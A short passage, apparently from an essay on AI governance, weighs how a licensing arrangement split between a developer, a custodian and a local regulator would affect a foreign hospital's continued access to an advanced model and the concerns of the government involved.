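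Under this arrangement, an order to the developer alone would not have cut off a foreign hospital, because the custodian and the local regulator could have renewed its licence. That would reassure the hospital and worry the government that gave the order. The arrangement would be equally worrying if the developer had discovered a serious danger and the other two did not believe it. Requiring all three holders to agree would fix this but would let any one of them shut the hospital's system down. A government that treats advanced models as a national security matter is unlikely to let its companies accept renewal without the developer, and foreign customers have little reason to trust a system that requires all three to agree.
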